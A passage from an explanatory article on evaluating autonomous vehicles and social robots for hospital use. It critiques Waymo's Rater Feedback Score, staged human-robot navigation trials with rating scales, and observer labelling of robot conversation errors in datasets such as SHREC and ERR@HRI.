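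For each segment, labellers watch the whole video and pick the critical moment, when the car has to make an important decision. Software then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, groups them by type of manoeuvre, and gives raters a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these paths, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults. Taken literally, these rules give a path whose only fault is a collision a score of 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A hospital that borrows the method should tie each deduction to the severity of the fault.

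The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a policy's planned position with each rated path at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. The program divides the sideways error and the lengthwise error by a tolerance for each, and calls the larger result d. If raters gave the path a score of s, the plan earns:

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Within the tolerances, d is at most 1 and the plan earns all of s. When d is 2, the plan earns a tenth of s. The program takes the best result from the three paths at each time, averages the results for the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

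At 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) and above, the tolerances are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, down to half those values at 1.4 m/s and below.

Suppose a car is moving at 6.2 m/s, which makes the tolerances three-quarters of their full size. Raters gave 10 to a path that slows for a cyclist and 6 to one that carries on. At 3 seconds, a new plan is 3.6 m ahead of the slowing path, where the tolerance is 3 m, so d (the distance divided by the tolerance) is 1.2 and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. At 5 seconds, it is 8.1 m ahead of the slowing path, where the tolerance is 5.4 m, and would score only 3.2 against that path, but it is within tolerance of the path that carries on, so it scores 6. The final score is the average of 6.3 and 6, about 6.2.

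The usual alternative is to measure the average distance between the plan and the path the car took, which penalises a plan for passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded car passed on the right. The RFS can accept both. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public competition, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures. One model's RFS also rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they trained it on rare scenes, gave it more cameras and let it make several attempts at each plan. These changes should help, so the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that cars with higher scores crash less.

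### What a high score can hide

As of October 2026, the best published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, which *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reports for its own system. The runner-up has 8.079, and the lowest of the eleven methods in the paper's comparison has 7.84. An average of 8.1 could come from a policy whose plans were all fairly good, or from one where about 69% of plans were perfect and 31% got the minimum of 4. The second policy would be far more worrying, and the average alone can't rule it out.

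A harmless turn that the raters never considered also gets the minimum score of 4, the same as driving into the cyclist. Because the program checks only two instants, a plan could hit someone at 2 seconds, return to the approved path by 3, and still score 10.

Taking the best of the three results can also give a bad plan a high score. Suppose raters gave 10 to a path that stops before a pedestrian crossing and 3 to one that stops 6 m further on, among the pedestrians. At full tolerance, a plan that copies the bad path exactly is still within the 7.2 m allowed around the good one at 5 seconds. If it is also within 4 m at 3 seconds, it scores 10. *NTR* (2026), which reports results on the same benchmark, says instead that a plan gets the score of the closest rated path. Under that rule the plan would get 3, which the program would raise to 4. Anyone comparing RFS results should check which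 rule the program used.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) shows real cases of plans that scored a perfect 10 despite obvious dangers. One plan was heading for the edge of the road on a sharp turn. Another did not yield to a cyclist, although the car in the recording had yielded. That fault began with the human ratings, because raters had given a 10 to a path that didn't yield either. Waymo's raters could see what other road users did next in the recording, so they were exposed to the outcome, unlike the hospital's reviewers. Those road users also could not react to the path that the raters were judging.

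Engineers can also train a policy to raise its RFS. *FROST-Drive* (2026) describes a model trained directly on a version of the score. The model scored 7.856, third among the listed entries, but its average distance from the recorded path over 5 seconds was 3.57 m, compared with 2.65 m for the leader. *FROST-Drive* presents this as an expected trade-off of favouring safe paths over exact imitation. The model could equally have learned to stray as far as the score's tolerances allow, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

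The score also rates a plan that is never driven. When the team that scored 8.135 let a version of its system drive through 300 reconstructed scenes, the system caused a collision or left the road in 38 of them.

A hospital would first need to tighten the RFS's tolerances. At walking pace, the RFS allows an error of 2 m along the direction of travel 3 seconds into a plan. If the reviewers' ideal path stopped 1 m from the walking frame, a plan that stopped 20 cm from the frame would still get full marks.

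## Asking people who met the robot to rate it

An expert who scores a robot's path may not know how the patient in its way felt, so someone has to ask the patient. This is hard on a working ward, where people hurry off and no two encounters are alike. Researchers therefore often stage encounters in which a recruited participant walks past the robot more than once and rates it each time.

In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) described the procedure that later studies built on. They wanted a test that used real people and a real robot but was cheap enough to repeat and simple enough for other laboratories to copy.

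### Running a staged trial

The first job is to define the scenarios. A scenario is a common kind of encounter, reduced to a start point and an end point for the robot and a short instruction for the person. Pirk and colleagues used five:

| Scenario | What happens | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | Person and robot head straight towards each other | Move aside early |
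| Intersection wait | Their paths cross and the person keeps walking | Slow down, stop, and go on once the person is out of sight |
| Intersection gesture | Both stop, and the person waves the robot on | Go first |
| Narrow doorway | Both need the same door | Wait outside if the person got there first |
| Blind corner | They meet at a corner that neither can see round | Give way, or foresee the meeting and avoid it |

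A hospital should add the situations its own reviewers keep finding, such as a robot coming up behind a patient with a walking frame. Francis and colleagues recommend a "scenario card" for each, which lists the layout, the robot's task, what the person should do, how to measure success and how the encounter might fail. The card for a frontal approach specifies a space wide enough for the robot and the person to pass each other, since a narrower corridor poses a different problem. But the card shouldn't specify how the robot gets past, because slowing down and swinging wide may both be acceptable.

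For the briefing, Okunevich, Hilaire and colleagues (2022), in *Software-hardware Integration and Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation*, suggest small, exact instructions, such as walking three metres in a straight line, because people interpret "walk around the room" in different ways. They also had each participant carry three cartons across a room of 2.5 by 4 metres while the robot moved about in it. Busy people probably notice a robot less, so this is closer to a nurse's experience than walking up to a robot to judge it.

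Francis and colleagues say that researchers running any trial with real people must have a way to stop the robot, obtain participants' consent, respect their privacy and time, and decide beforehand what they want to learn. A university may also need approval from an ethics board.

The participant should rate each run as soon as it ends. In Pirk and colleagues' trial, a run took 15 to 45 seconds and the rating another 20 to 40. They ran each scenario 10 times in each of two places, for a total of 100 runs. At that rate, the runs and ratings would take between one hour and about two hours and twenty minutes, not counting the time to reset between runs. Okunevich and colleagues saved time by giving participants a single questionnaire after they had worked alongside four robot policies and a human, but participants then had to remember which was which.

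Resetting means returning the robot and the person to their starting points and checking that nothing else has changed. Francis and colleagues warn that a low battery can slow a robot and that lighting can affect its performance, so the hospital should record both. If the trial compares policies, the order should be random and participants shouldn't know which policy is running.

A person can rate a robot only so many times. *Gesture2Path* (Cuan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used the same protocol to test a robot that responds to hand signals. Each participant was to perform 70 gestures and answer four questions after each one. The session lasted at least 90 minutes, and one of the 12 participants gave up halfway. Random order prevents one policy from getting all the ratings people give when tired.

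### Comparing two policies

Participants in Pirk and colleagues' trial rated four or five statements per scenario, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer 0 if they couldn't tell or something had gone wrong. Analysts should count the zeros separately, because averaging them in would treat them as ratings worse than "strongly disagree".

Some statements are positive about the robot and others are critical, so a high rating can be good or bad. Reverse-coding fixes this by subtracting each rating of a critical statement from 6, so a 5 for "The robot obstructed my path" becomes a 1.

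Pirk and colleagues compared two policies on the frontal approach, with 20 runs each. The baseline used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement and carries out the first part of it. The newer policy added a neural network that had learned from 300 human-driven runs and suggested points for the robot to steer towards. These are the average ratings, before and after reverse-coding statements 2 and 4:

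| Statement | Baseline, as rated | Baseline, coded | New policy, as rated | New policy, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It moved to avoid me | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2. It obstructed my path | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 3. It kept a safe and comfortable distance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4. It nearly collided with me | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 5. It was clear what it wanted to do | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
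| Average | 3.02 | 2.14 | 3.30 | 4.38 |

Pirk and colleagues report 2.2 and 4.3. Rounding in the statement averages is enough to explain the small differences. Without reverse-coding, the policies would score 3.0 and 3.3 and look almost equally good.

The gap of more than two points is large, but the researchers tested the new policy in the same scenario it had learned from. *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (2022) reused the protocol and tested policies at a second location. One policy that had learned from human driving scored 4.16 at the blind corner where its training examples were recorded. At a different corner it scored 3.17, and in 20% of runs it failed to reach its goal or triggered a safety stop. A hospital should stage some of its trials in corridors that the engineers didn't use for training.

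### The robot that drove onto a foot

In one of Pirk and colleagues' blind-corner runs, the baseline policy drove the robot onto a participant's foot. The contact was brief and, they write, hardly noticeable to an outside observer. The participant strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them, disagreed that it had stopped to let them pass, and strongly agreed that they had had to move around it. Pirk and colleagues use the case to argue for asking the people who meet the robot to rate it. This is a single event, and they didn't ask observers to rate it, but contact this slight would plausibly not be visible on video from a camera across the hall.

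The ratings were less clear about the collision itself. The participant chose "neutral" when asked whether the robot had "nearly collided" with them, which is perhaps a reasonable answer from someone the robot had actually hit. After reverse-coding, the four ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 1, which average 1.75. That is less than half a point below the baseline's average of 2.2 over its 20 frontal approaches, so anyone who saw only the scores might take the run for another case of mediocre social behaviour.

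The form therefore needs a separate question about contact, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers. The hospital should keep this answer out of the average and send every "yes" or "not sure" to a reviewer, along with the recording.

### Testing the claim that the ratings are reliable

Pirk and colleagues ran the frontal approach 30 times with three participants, whose overall averages were 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. They took this as a sign of good reliability between raters, but similar averages don't show that people agree. Three people who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would also all average near 3.

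The three participants disagreed more on individual statements than their overall averages suggest. For "It was clear what the robot wanted to do", they averaged 3.4, 2.2 and 2.5, so one leaned towards finding the robot clear and the other two towards finding it unclear. The robot may also have behaved differently for each person, since each rated different runs.

To test whether ratings stay stable over time, Pirk and colleagues ran the same scenario another 90 times on different dates, all with one participant. The overall averages for the three batches were 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. But the average for "The robot nearly collided with me", the statement most closely connected with safety, went from 2.0 to 1.0 to 3.0, a range of half the scale. Ninety runs with one person also can't show how other people would react, whatever the sample-size calculation.

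The overall averages match the published statement averages only if those are used as printed, without reverse-coding. Pirk and colleagues may have reversed the relevant ratings before printing them, although they didn't do so for the policy comparison. If they forgot to reverse them, the correct overall averages are 3.2, 3.1 and 2.6, and the last batch looks noticeably worse than the first two. A hospital can avoid such doubts by keeping the raw ratings and labelling any reversed ones.

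The policy comparison is better evidence for the protocol. Ratings differed by two points between policies but only a few tenths between people or batches, so the method can probably distinguish a rude robot from a polite one. It is much less certain that it can distinguish between two fairly polite robots.

### What the briefing does to the ratings

Before a frontal approach, Pirk and colleagues told participants where to walk, when to start, and that "the robot is expected to yield". A participant who expects the robot to give way may keep walking when she would otherwise have stepped aside, which tests the robot harder. If the robot doesn't yield, she may also rate it lower than a hospital visitor who had no idea what to expect, because it didn't do what she was told it would.

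This does little harm to a comparison between two policies if everyone hears the same words. It matters much more if the hospital wants to claim that visitors will find the robot acceptable. The hospital could give half the participants a neutral briefing, such as "Walk to the far door at your normal speed. A robot will be using the corridor too," and the other half Pirk and colleagues' version. If the ratings differ, the neutral group's are the better guide to how visitors would rate the robot.

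Francis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot showed people in advance how it signalled its direction, which significantly reduced the number of conflicts in a hallway. A hospital might give its staff a similar demonstration, but ratings from participants who have seen the signals beforehand don't apply to visitors who haven't.

### Choosing the questions

Engineers can learn what to fix from people's ratings of statements written for one scenario. General questionnaires measure a broader impression, and some have the advantage that many researchers have already used them on other robots.

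| Questions | What they measure | Length | Main weakness for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario statements | Particular actions in one kind of encounter | 4 or 5 statements | Scores from different scenarios answer different questions |
| Godspeed | How humanlike, lifelike, likeable and intelligent the robot seems, and how safe the person feels | 24 pairs of opposite words | Pairs such as "dead–alive" have little to do with sharing a corridor |
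| Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) | Warmth, competence and discomfort | 18 adjectives | No questions about what the robot did |
| Perceived Social Intelligence scales | Whether the robot seems to notice, understand and adapt to people, and whether it seems helpful or rude | 20 short scales | Too long to repeat after every run |
| Single acceptance question | Overall acceptance | 1 question | No clue to what went wrong |

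(Okunevich and colleagues count 29 questions in Godspeed.)

A scenario statement can unfairly lower a robot's score if it describes only one form of good behaviour. One statement for the blind corner was "The robot stopped to let me pass", but a robot could swing wide and never need to stop. In the *Learning Model Predictive Controllers* trial, all three policies averaged about 2 on this statement, including the ones that participants otherwise liked, and it didn't correlate strongly with the other blind-corner statements. The study's own policy scored 3.87 at the unfamiliar corner, but would have scored 4.20 without this statement.

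The researchers also added three general questions: whether the robot kept to social norms, whether the person would feel comfortable around it, and how good its motion was overall. To see whether the answers belonged together, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions rises and falls together. In its standardised form, for k questions with an average correlation of r, it is:

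α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or more. The three general questions reached 0.92 at the blind corner and 0.99 when a person stood in the robot's way. The second figure implies an average correlation of about 0.97 between the questions, so asking only one might have worked almost as well. Part of the consistency probably came from testing a very unpopular policy alongside two popular ones, since people rate a plainly bad robot low on every question. The 240 questionnaires came from only nine people, all on the research team, and the paper calls the trial a pilot.

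Okunevich and colleagues tried to replace a long questionnaire with a single question, "Could you rate the general behavior of the agent?" Answers run from 1 (not accepting the behaviour) to 5 (accepting it). They compared this rating with 12 questions from Godspeed and concluded that the single question could be an alternative. The evidence is thin, because the participants were seven members of their own laboratory and the paper shows similar-looking bars but gives no correlation between the two measures. The difference between the measures also reversed direction when a person did the robot's job.

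Answers to the single question showed that one policy had the lowest acceptance even though it never touched anybody. A collision count would have missed this. For a busy ward, one question is better than none, but the hospital should follow up a low score by asking what bothered the person.

The choice of statements can also determine in advance which policy gets the higher average rating. Cuan and colleagues asked about safe distance, clarity, whether the robot had responded correctly to the gesture, and whether it had paid attention. Their new policy had the higher average for every gesture, but the baseline couldn't see gestures, so it was bound to do badly on responding to them correctly. The baseline scored higher on safe distance for all four gestures, apparently because it gave people more room, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A hospital that cared most about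 distance might prefer the baseline.

A sensible compromise is to ask four or five scenario questions and the contact question after each run, and to give RoSAS only after the last run with each policy, because rating all 18 of its adjectives after each of 20 runs would mean 360 answers per person. Its discomfort adjectives, such as "scary" and "dangerous", are the most useful here.

### Common mistakes with rating scales

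*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 papers published from 2016 to 2019 at a leading conference on human-robot interaction. Only three used properly designed rating scales and analysed them correctly. Schrum and colleagues admit to similar mistakes in their own earlier work. The other 107 papers were not necessarily wrong, and the count mixes serious faults with lesser ones, such as failing to report a check of a statistical test's assumptions. Still, about 18% of the papers measured something complex, such as trust, with fewer than four questions.

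They advise using at least four questions for anything complex, offering five to nine possible answers, and keeping the whole survey under about 40 questions. Each question should cover one idea. Pirk and colleagues' "safe and comfortable distance" covers two, so a participant who felt safe but uncomfortable has no good answer. Where possible, researchers should use an established scale such as RoSAS instead of inventing one. If they write their own, a high alpha isn't enough to show that it measures a single thing, because alpha rises with the number of questions. With an average correlation of 0.3 between questions, four questions have an alpha of 0.63 and twelve have 0.84.

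It is harder to decide whether to include critical statements. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In one experiment that Schrum and colleagues describe, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it negatively. Mixing positive and critical statements helps cancel out this tendency. Someone who answers "agree" to everything on the frontal-approach form gets an average of 3.2 after reverse-coding, close to neutral, instead of 4. But critical statements also confuse people. A participant who misreads "nearly collided" and ticks 5 instead of 1 lowers the average for that run by 0.8. Schrum and colleagues found the evidence too divided to recommend either approach.

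Francis and colleagues suggest avoiding this by asking a direct question and writing answers to fit it. "How safe was the robot's motion?" could have answers from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". This format has no statements to agree with, so none need to be reversed. Their example has only four answers apart from "not applicable", so a hospital that follows Schrum and colleagues would add a fifth.

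Analysts also make mistakes when they summarise ratings. The step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", so Schrum and colleagues prefer the median to the average for a single question. They are more comfortable with averages of total scores from several related questions. By that standard, the averages for individual statements in Pirk and colleagues' paper are rough guides at best.

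Testing each statement separately also produces false positives. If two policies are equally good and an analyst compares them on five unrelated statements, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 1% here. When Schrum and colleagues applied it to papers that had left it out, an average of 40% of the reported results stopped being statistically significant. Cuan and colleagues reported a significant difference on their main statement, about responding to the gesture, but the p-value was 0.059, which misses even the usual uncorrected threshold of 0.05. The new policy very likely did respond better, since the baseline ignored gestures, but the p-value doesn't establish it.

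### First meetings and familiar robots

People change their behaviour as they get to know a robot. Francis and colleagues describe a novelty effect, in which people adjust their expectations during the first encounters and measures such as time and smoothness can improve immediately, even though the robot has not changed. People keep adjusting after that, and may react differently on the hundredth encounter than on the tenth.

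Participants may learn how a robot moves during a study, which can make it hard to compare policies. Okunevich and colleagues found that the robot delayed participants less with each successive experiment. They couldn't tell from the results whether the later policies were easier to work around or people had learned how the robot moved. They could have separated the two explanations if each policy had come first equally often.

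The effect of novelty is sometimes worth measuring, though. A visitor may meet the hospital's robot only once, so his first reaction is the one that matters. A nurse will meet it several times a shift, and her rating from the first morning is a poor guide to how she will feel months later. The hospital should ask every participant how often they have met the robot, report first encounters separately, and ask the same nurses again after one month and after three. It should compare the later ratings with the logs, because familiarity can make people more forgiving. Francis and colleagues mention a long-term study of an assistive robot whose faults didn't affect how well people accepted it overall.

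### Who is missing from the trials

Most of these trials recruited whoever was nearby. Cuan and colleagues recruited ten men and two women, all of whom had already used the robot in their work. None of those who gave an age was over 34. Pirk and colleagues don't describe their participants at all. Some newer work still recruits this way. *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) recruited 24 people, mostly students and university staff, and required unimpaired speech, hearing and mobility.

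Such rules can make sense in an early experiment, but a hospital is full of the people they exclude. A visitor who can avoid a badly placed robot with one step and a wheelchair user who has to reverse down the corridor might both "agree" that the robot obstructed their path. The robot may be at a small child's face height, and the child may run at it and may not understand a five-point scale. For children, the hospital could use a row of faces instead of words and should ask a parent's permission.

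Even if the hospital includes a few people from each group, averaging everyone's ratings together can hide one group's low ratings. Suppose 36 participants who walk unaided rate the robot 4.5 and four wheelchair users rate it 2.0. The overall average is still an excellent-looking 4.25. The hospital should publish the two results separately. It should also recruit a larger proportion of wheelchair users than it has among its visitors, because four people give only a rough idea of how the rest would respond. If it also needs an overall figure, it can use the same weighting as for its recordings.

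Frail patients need a different approach, since nobody should stage a near miss with someone who might fall. The trial can begin with staff, then bring in volunteers who use walking aids, with the robot at reduced speed and a safety operator beside it. The hospital can ask patients who can't safely take part about their ordinary encounters with the robot soon after they happen. The interviewer should approach every tenth person who passes the robot, whether or not they look willing to talk, and record how many refuse, because people the robot has just frightened may be the least willing to stop and fill in a form.

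## Having observers label recorded interactions

Observers can watch recorded interactions and mark the moments when the robot treated a visitor well or badly. This works even if the visitor declined to be interviewed. It is especially useful for conversations, because someone who talks to a robot for ten minutes and rates it 3 out of 5 may not remember which reply annoyed them.

Suppose the hospital also has a talking robot at its reception desk and records people who consent. A man tells the robot that an ambulance brought his father in last night, and it replies, "Great! Which department would you like?" An observer marks where this exchange starts and ends and labels it a social error, which is robot behaviour that departs from what people expect and lowers their view of the robot's social competence. The observer picks the aspect of social behaviour that went wrong (here, the response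 to emotion), explains why in a sentence, and writes what the robot should have done, such as offering to find the father's ward.

Observers should mark competent behaviour as well as errors. A robot that said almost nothing would make few errors, so counting only errors would favour it.

### Cutting up a conversation and naming what went wrong

*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public example of this kind of labelling. It covers 403 videos, totalling over 3,500 minutes, of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot with a screen and no arms. The videos come from three studies. In one, Jibo used ChatGPT to exchange personal stories with people. In the other two, it was a well-being coach in student dormitories and private homes. Three trained undergraduates made 10,353 annotations, of which 56% marked competent behaviour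 and 43% marked errors.

*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) lists one SHREC conversation with 17 error labels and 17 competence labels. A single verdict on the whole conversation would have hidden most of this detail.

The SHREC observers chose where each segment began and ended. One competent moment lasts two seconds and one error lasts 43, so fixed-length windows would have split some events and surrounded others with unrelated footage. But two observers may choose different boundaries, or one may notice a moment that the other misses.

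Observers chose one or more of seven social attributes for each segment. The examples below come from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025).

| Attribute | Competent behaviour | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions: responding to how someone feels | The robot suggests resources that fit the mood the user entered on a tablet | The user says a flat "ok" and the robot answers "sweet" |
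| Engagement: responding to interest or boredom | The robot describes an activity and asks whether the user wants to try it | The user walks out of view and the robot keeps talking |
| Conversational mechanics: taking turns and timing replies | The robot waits for the user to say her name before it replies | The user finishes her story and the robot stays silent |
| Knowledge state: keeping track of what each side knows | The robot uses the name the user gave earlier | The user gives a long, personal answer and the robot says only "thanks for sharing" |
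| User intention: working out what someone wants | The robot continues when the user says "I'm ready", as agreed | The user says she knows a topic and the robot explains it anyway |
| Social context and relationships: keeping to a suitable role | The robot, as a coach, encourages the user to practise gratitude every day | The robot repeatedly fails to respond, so the user has to lead the session |
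| Social norms and routines: following ordinary manners | The robot thanks the user at the end | The robot's mistakes annoy the user, and it tells him to stay positive instead of apologising |

Many segments involve several attributes. The "thanks for sharing" reply could just as easily count as a failure to respond to emotion. A hospital can use the attributes to sort errors into rough groups, but it shouldn't read much into a small change in one group's total.

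An attribute also doesn't identify the technical fault. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot that frustrated people because its internet connection slowed its replies. An observer would label this as conversational mechanics, but an engineer would need the logs to find the cause.

### Why observers agreed so often when other people did not

About 85% of the SHREC annotations overlapped, meaning more than one observer had independently marked the same segment. On these, the observers agreed 91.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But when Lee and colleagues gave people segments that were already cut, those people matched the original labels only 57% of the time when choosing between error, competence and neither, and 77% of the time when deciding only whether there was an error.

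Both results can be correct because the tasks were different. The 91.3% covers only segments that more than one observer had marked as notable, so the remaining question was mostly whether the robot had behaved well or badly. People given pre-cut segments also had to recognise those where nothing notable happened. If they judged the same segments consistently in both tests, the 20-point difference between 77% and 57% came entirely from confusing competent behaviour with unremarkable behaviour. The two are easy to confuse, since SHREC counts a polite goodbye as competent but someone else might reasonably call it ordinary.

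The original observers had also met several times to discuss hard cases, and they checked each other's work after labelling on their own. They still disagreed on 8.7%, which is exactly what the published agreement of 91.3% leaves over, so the published figure seems to describe the labels after this check. If so, the observers' independent agreement was probably lower. In a more extreme example, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), two coders labelled ten sessions separately, discussed every conflict and "reached 100% agreement". That figure doesn't measure how often the two would agree on the next session.

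Discussion can't fully explain the agreement, though. According to the 2025 version of the SHREC paper, an observer who joined later, with only the written guidelines and some example videos, agreed with the earlier labels 92.8% of the time. The guidelines therefore seem clear enough for a newcomer to apply, at least to moments already picked out by someone else.

A hospital should record how often observers mark the same moments, and how often they agree on the label before any discussion. It should also add some randomly chosen unmarked stretches to the second observer's queue, for the same reason that it audits unflagged corridor recordings. Labelling is affordable. Each observer took about one and a half times the length of the footage to label SHREC, and with two observers per video the total was roughly 180 hours and $3,200. At that rate, two observers would need 30 hours in total to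 label ten hours of conversations at the reception desk.

### Whether a model can do the labelling

Lee and colleagues tested 18 language and vision-language models on eight tasks. In the last four tasks in this table, people and models chose one of five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Error, competence or neither | 57% | 32% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
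| Error or not | 77% | 55% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| Name at least one correct attribute | 76% | 82% (GPT-4o, given examples) |
| Name exactly the right attributes | 24% | 4% (GPT-4o, with examples or step-by-step reasoning) |
| Say whether several attributes apply | 57% | 67% (InternVL2-8B) |
| Pick what the user said before the robot's reply | 77% | 66% (GPT-4o) |
| Pick the robot's suitable reply | 87% | 69% (GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning) |
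| Pick the reason for an error | 63% | 55% (GPT-4o, given examples) |
| Pick the better action | 54% | 48% (GPT-4o, given examples) |

(Attribute naming is one task with two scores.)

The three-way result is even worse than it looks, because half of the test segments were errors. A program that always answered "error" would have scored 50%, well above every model and only seven points below the people. The 82% for naming an attribute is also less impressive than it seems, since conversational mechanics applied to 70% of the segments and a program that always gave that answer would have scored 70%.

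The test's design may explain some of the low scores. The models that took images received 15 frames from each segment, and these can leave out a short pause or a glance away. Lee and colleagues also drew the wrong options for the "better action" task from other errors, and the 2025 version acknowledges that more than one option could sometimes be right.

The newest model in the table's source, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 29% on the three-way task and 40% on the error-or-not task, but it is an old model as of October 2026. Weiner and Korpan tested a newer model that Google designed for robots, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, on the story-sharing part of SHREC. It scored 29.6% from the transcript alone and 31.1% with one video frame added, results they call preliminary. Like Lee and colleagues, they dropped segments on which the observers disagreed, so the model did badly even without the most disputed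 cases.

This appears to be the only published SHREC result for a newer model, and a model designed for robots may not be the best one at judging conversation. *SocialCoAct* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current general-purpose models on a related skill, answering multiple-choice questions about filmed conversations between people, such as what a speaker intended or which gesture would suit a reply. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 77.5% overall and 46.5% on the hard questions, where guessing would score 25%. But the paper defined "hard" by how many of four other models got the question wrong, and none of the questions asked whether a robot had made a social error. The results therefore only suggest that current models might label errors better than those in the SHREC paper.

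Before using a model, a hospital should test it on a few hundred segments that its own observers have labelled, including plenty of unremarkable ones. It should compare the model with a second observer and with a program that always gives the most common answer. A cautious way to start is to divide the work as Ma and colleagues did. They had GPT-5.6 draft scene descriptions for experts to check, but had three people choose the suitable actions, because suitability depends on context and culture. The hospital's observers should write their own labels before they see a model's draft, since they might otherwise just approve it.

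### Detecting errors from people's reactions

Software can also check the person's reactions, such as a frown or an interruption, for signs that the robot has made a mistake. ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in which research teams try to do this.

For the 2024 competition, Spitale and colleagues used 89 sessions in which 23 employees talked to a robotic well-being coach at work. Two observers marked robot mistakes, such as interrupting, and separately marked times when the employee looked confused or uncomfortable. The labelled times add up to 6,719 seconds of mistakes, 7,057 seconds of awkwardness, and 11,417 seconds with at least one of the two. The two overlapped for 6,719 + 7,057 − 11,417 = 2,359 seconds, or about 35% of the mistake time. Employees may have noticed more than a third of the mistakes, since some may have reacted only after a mistake ended. Even so, software that used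 discomfort to detect mistakes would probably miss many of them and flag a lot of discomfort that had some other cause.

The 2025 competition used 101 sessions with a social robot or a voice assistant. Cao and colleagues' coders found 414 errors from the system's perspective, meaning that the robot departed from its design, and 224 from the user's perspective. They counted a user-perspective error when a user visibly tried to interrupt and correct the robot. They didn't ask users, so the count excludes cases where someone noticed a mistake but waited politely.

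The organisers' own program caught 39.5% of the system errors and 29.0% of the user-perspective errors in 20 test sessions, with 163 and 97 false alarms respectively. Its accuracy on short windows of user-perspective data was 97%, but only about 3% of the windows contained such an error, so a program that never reported an error would have been about as accurate.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) moved from studying users to studying bystanders. In one task, software had to tell from people's faces whether they were watching a video of a failure. In the other, people saw the start of an action and guessed whether it would end badly, and the software had to infer that guess. The organisers' programs did barely better than chance on both tasks. Three teams entered, and each beat the organisers' program on at least one task. The labels in the second task record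 people's guesses rather than what happened next, so even a perfect program would detect only that someone expects trouble.

For now, a hospital could use visible reactions as one more way to choose which recordings to label, but it shouldn't treat a calm face as evidence that the robot behaved well.

### Conversations that continue over many sessions

Observers can't detect some errors from a single recording. One SHREC observer wrote that Jibo should have skipped a session because it had already done the same thing at least twice, which that day's video alone would not have shown. When the same outpatient talks to the reception robot every week, observers need at least a summary of the earlier conversations.

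In *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Social Conversations with Robots*, Paetzel-Prüsmann, Lehman and colleagues (2024) studied repeated conversations with a storytelling robot at Disney Research. Visitors could talk to it alone or in groups, return as often as they liked, and rate the whole experience from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers interviewed 28 colleagues about what makes a good conversation, then compared features from the robot's logs with the visitors' ratings.

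The visitors who gave the lowest rating had talked to the robot for an average of 14.2 minutes in total, compared with 29.7 minutes for those who gave the highest. The robot also failed to recognise what visitors wanted in 20.9% of requests from the lowest raters, compared with 15.7% from the highest. But these relationships were weak. The strongest correlation, for total time, was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Visitors may also have talked longer because they were enjoying the conversation, so the time may not have caused the higher ratings. At a reception desk, a long conversation could also mean that the robot hasn't understood the question.

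Visitors who more often talked over the robot gave slightly higher ratings, so an observer who marked every overlap as an interruption would have penalised some lively conversations. The researchers expected engaged visitors to return straight after a dramatic moment in the story, but doing so was not significantly related to the ratings.

Most visitors left without giving a rating, and very bad experiences were heavily under-represented. Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues were still working on a model to combine the features into one quality score when they published. A hospital could use these features to notice changes in conversations from month to month, and then have observers find out why.

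### Whose norms the labels reflect

All the SHREC recordings come from the United States, and Lee and colleagues warn that conversational norms vary across cultures and among autistic and other neurodivergent people. A model trained on the labels may therefore learn these observers' habits instead of rules that hold everywhere. Participants in the original studies were as old as 83, but the observers were undergraduates. The later observer's 92.8% agreement doesn't show whether older people or people from other cultures would choose the same labels.

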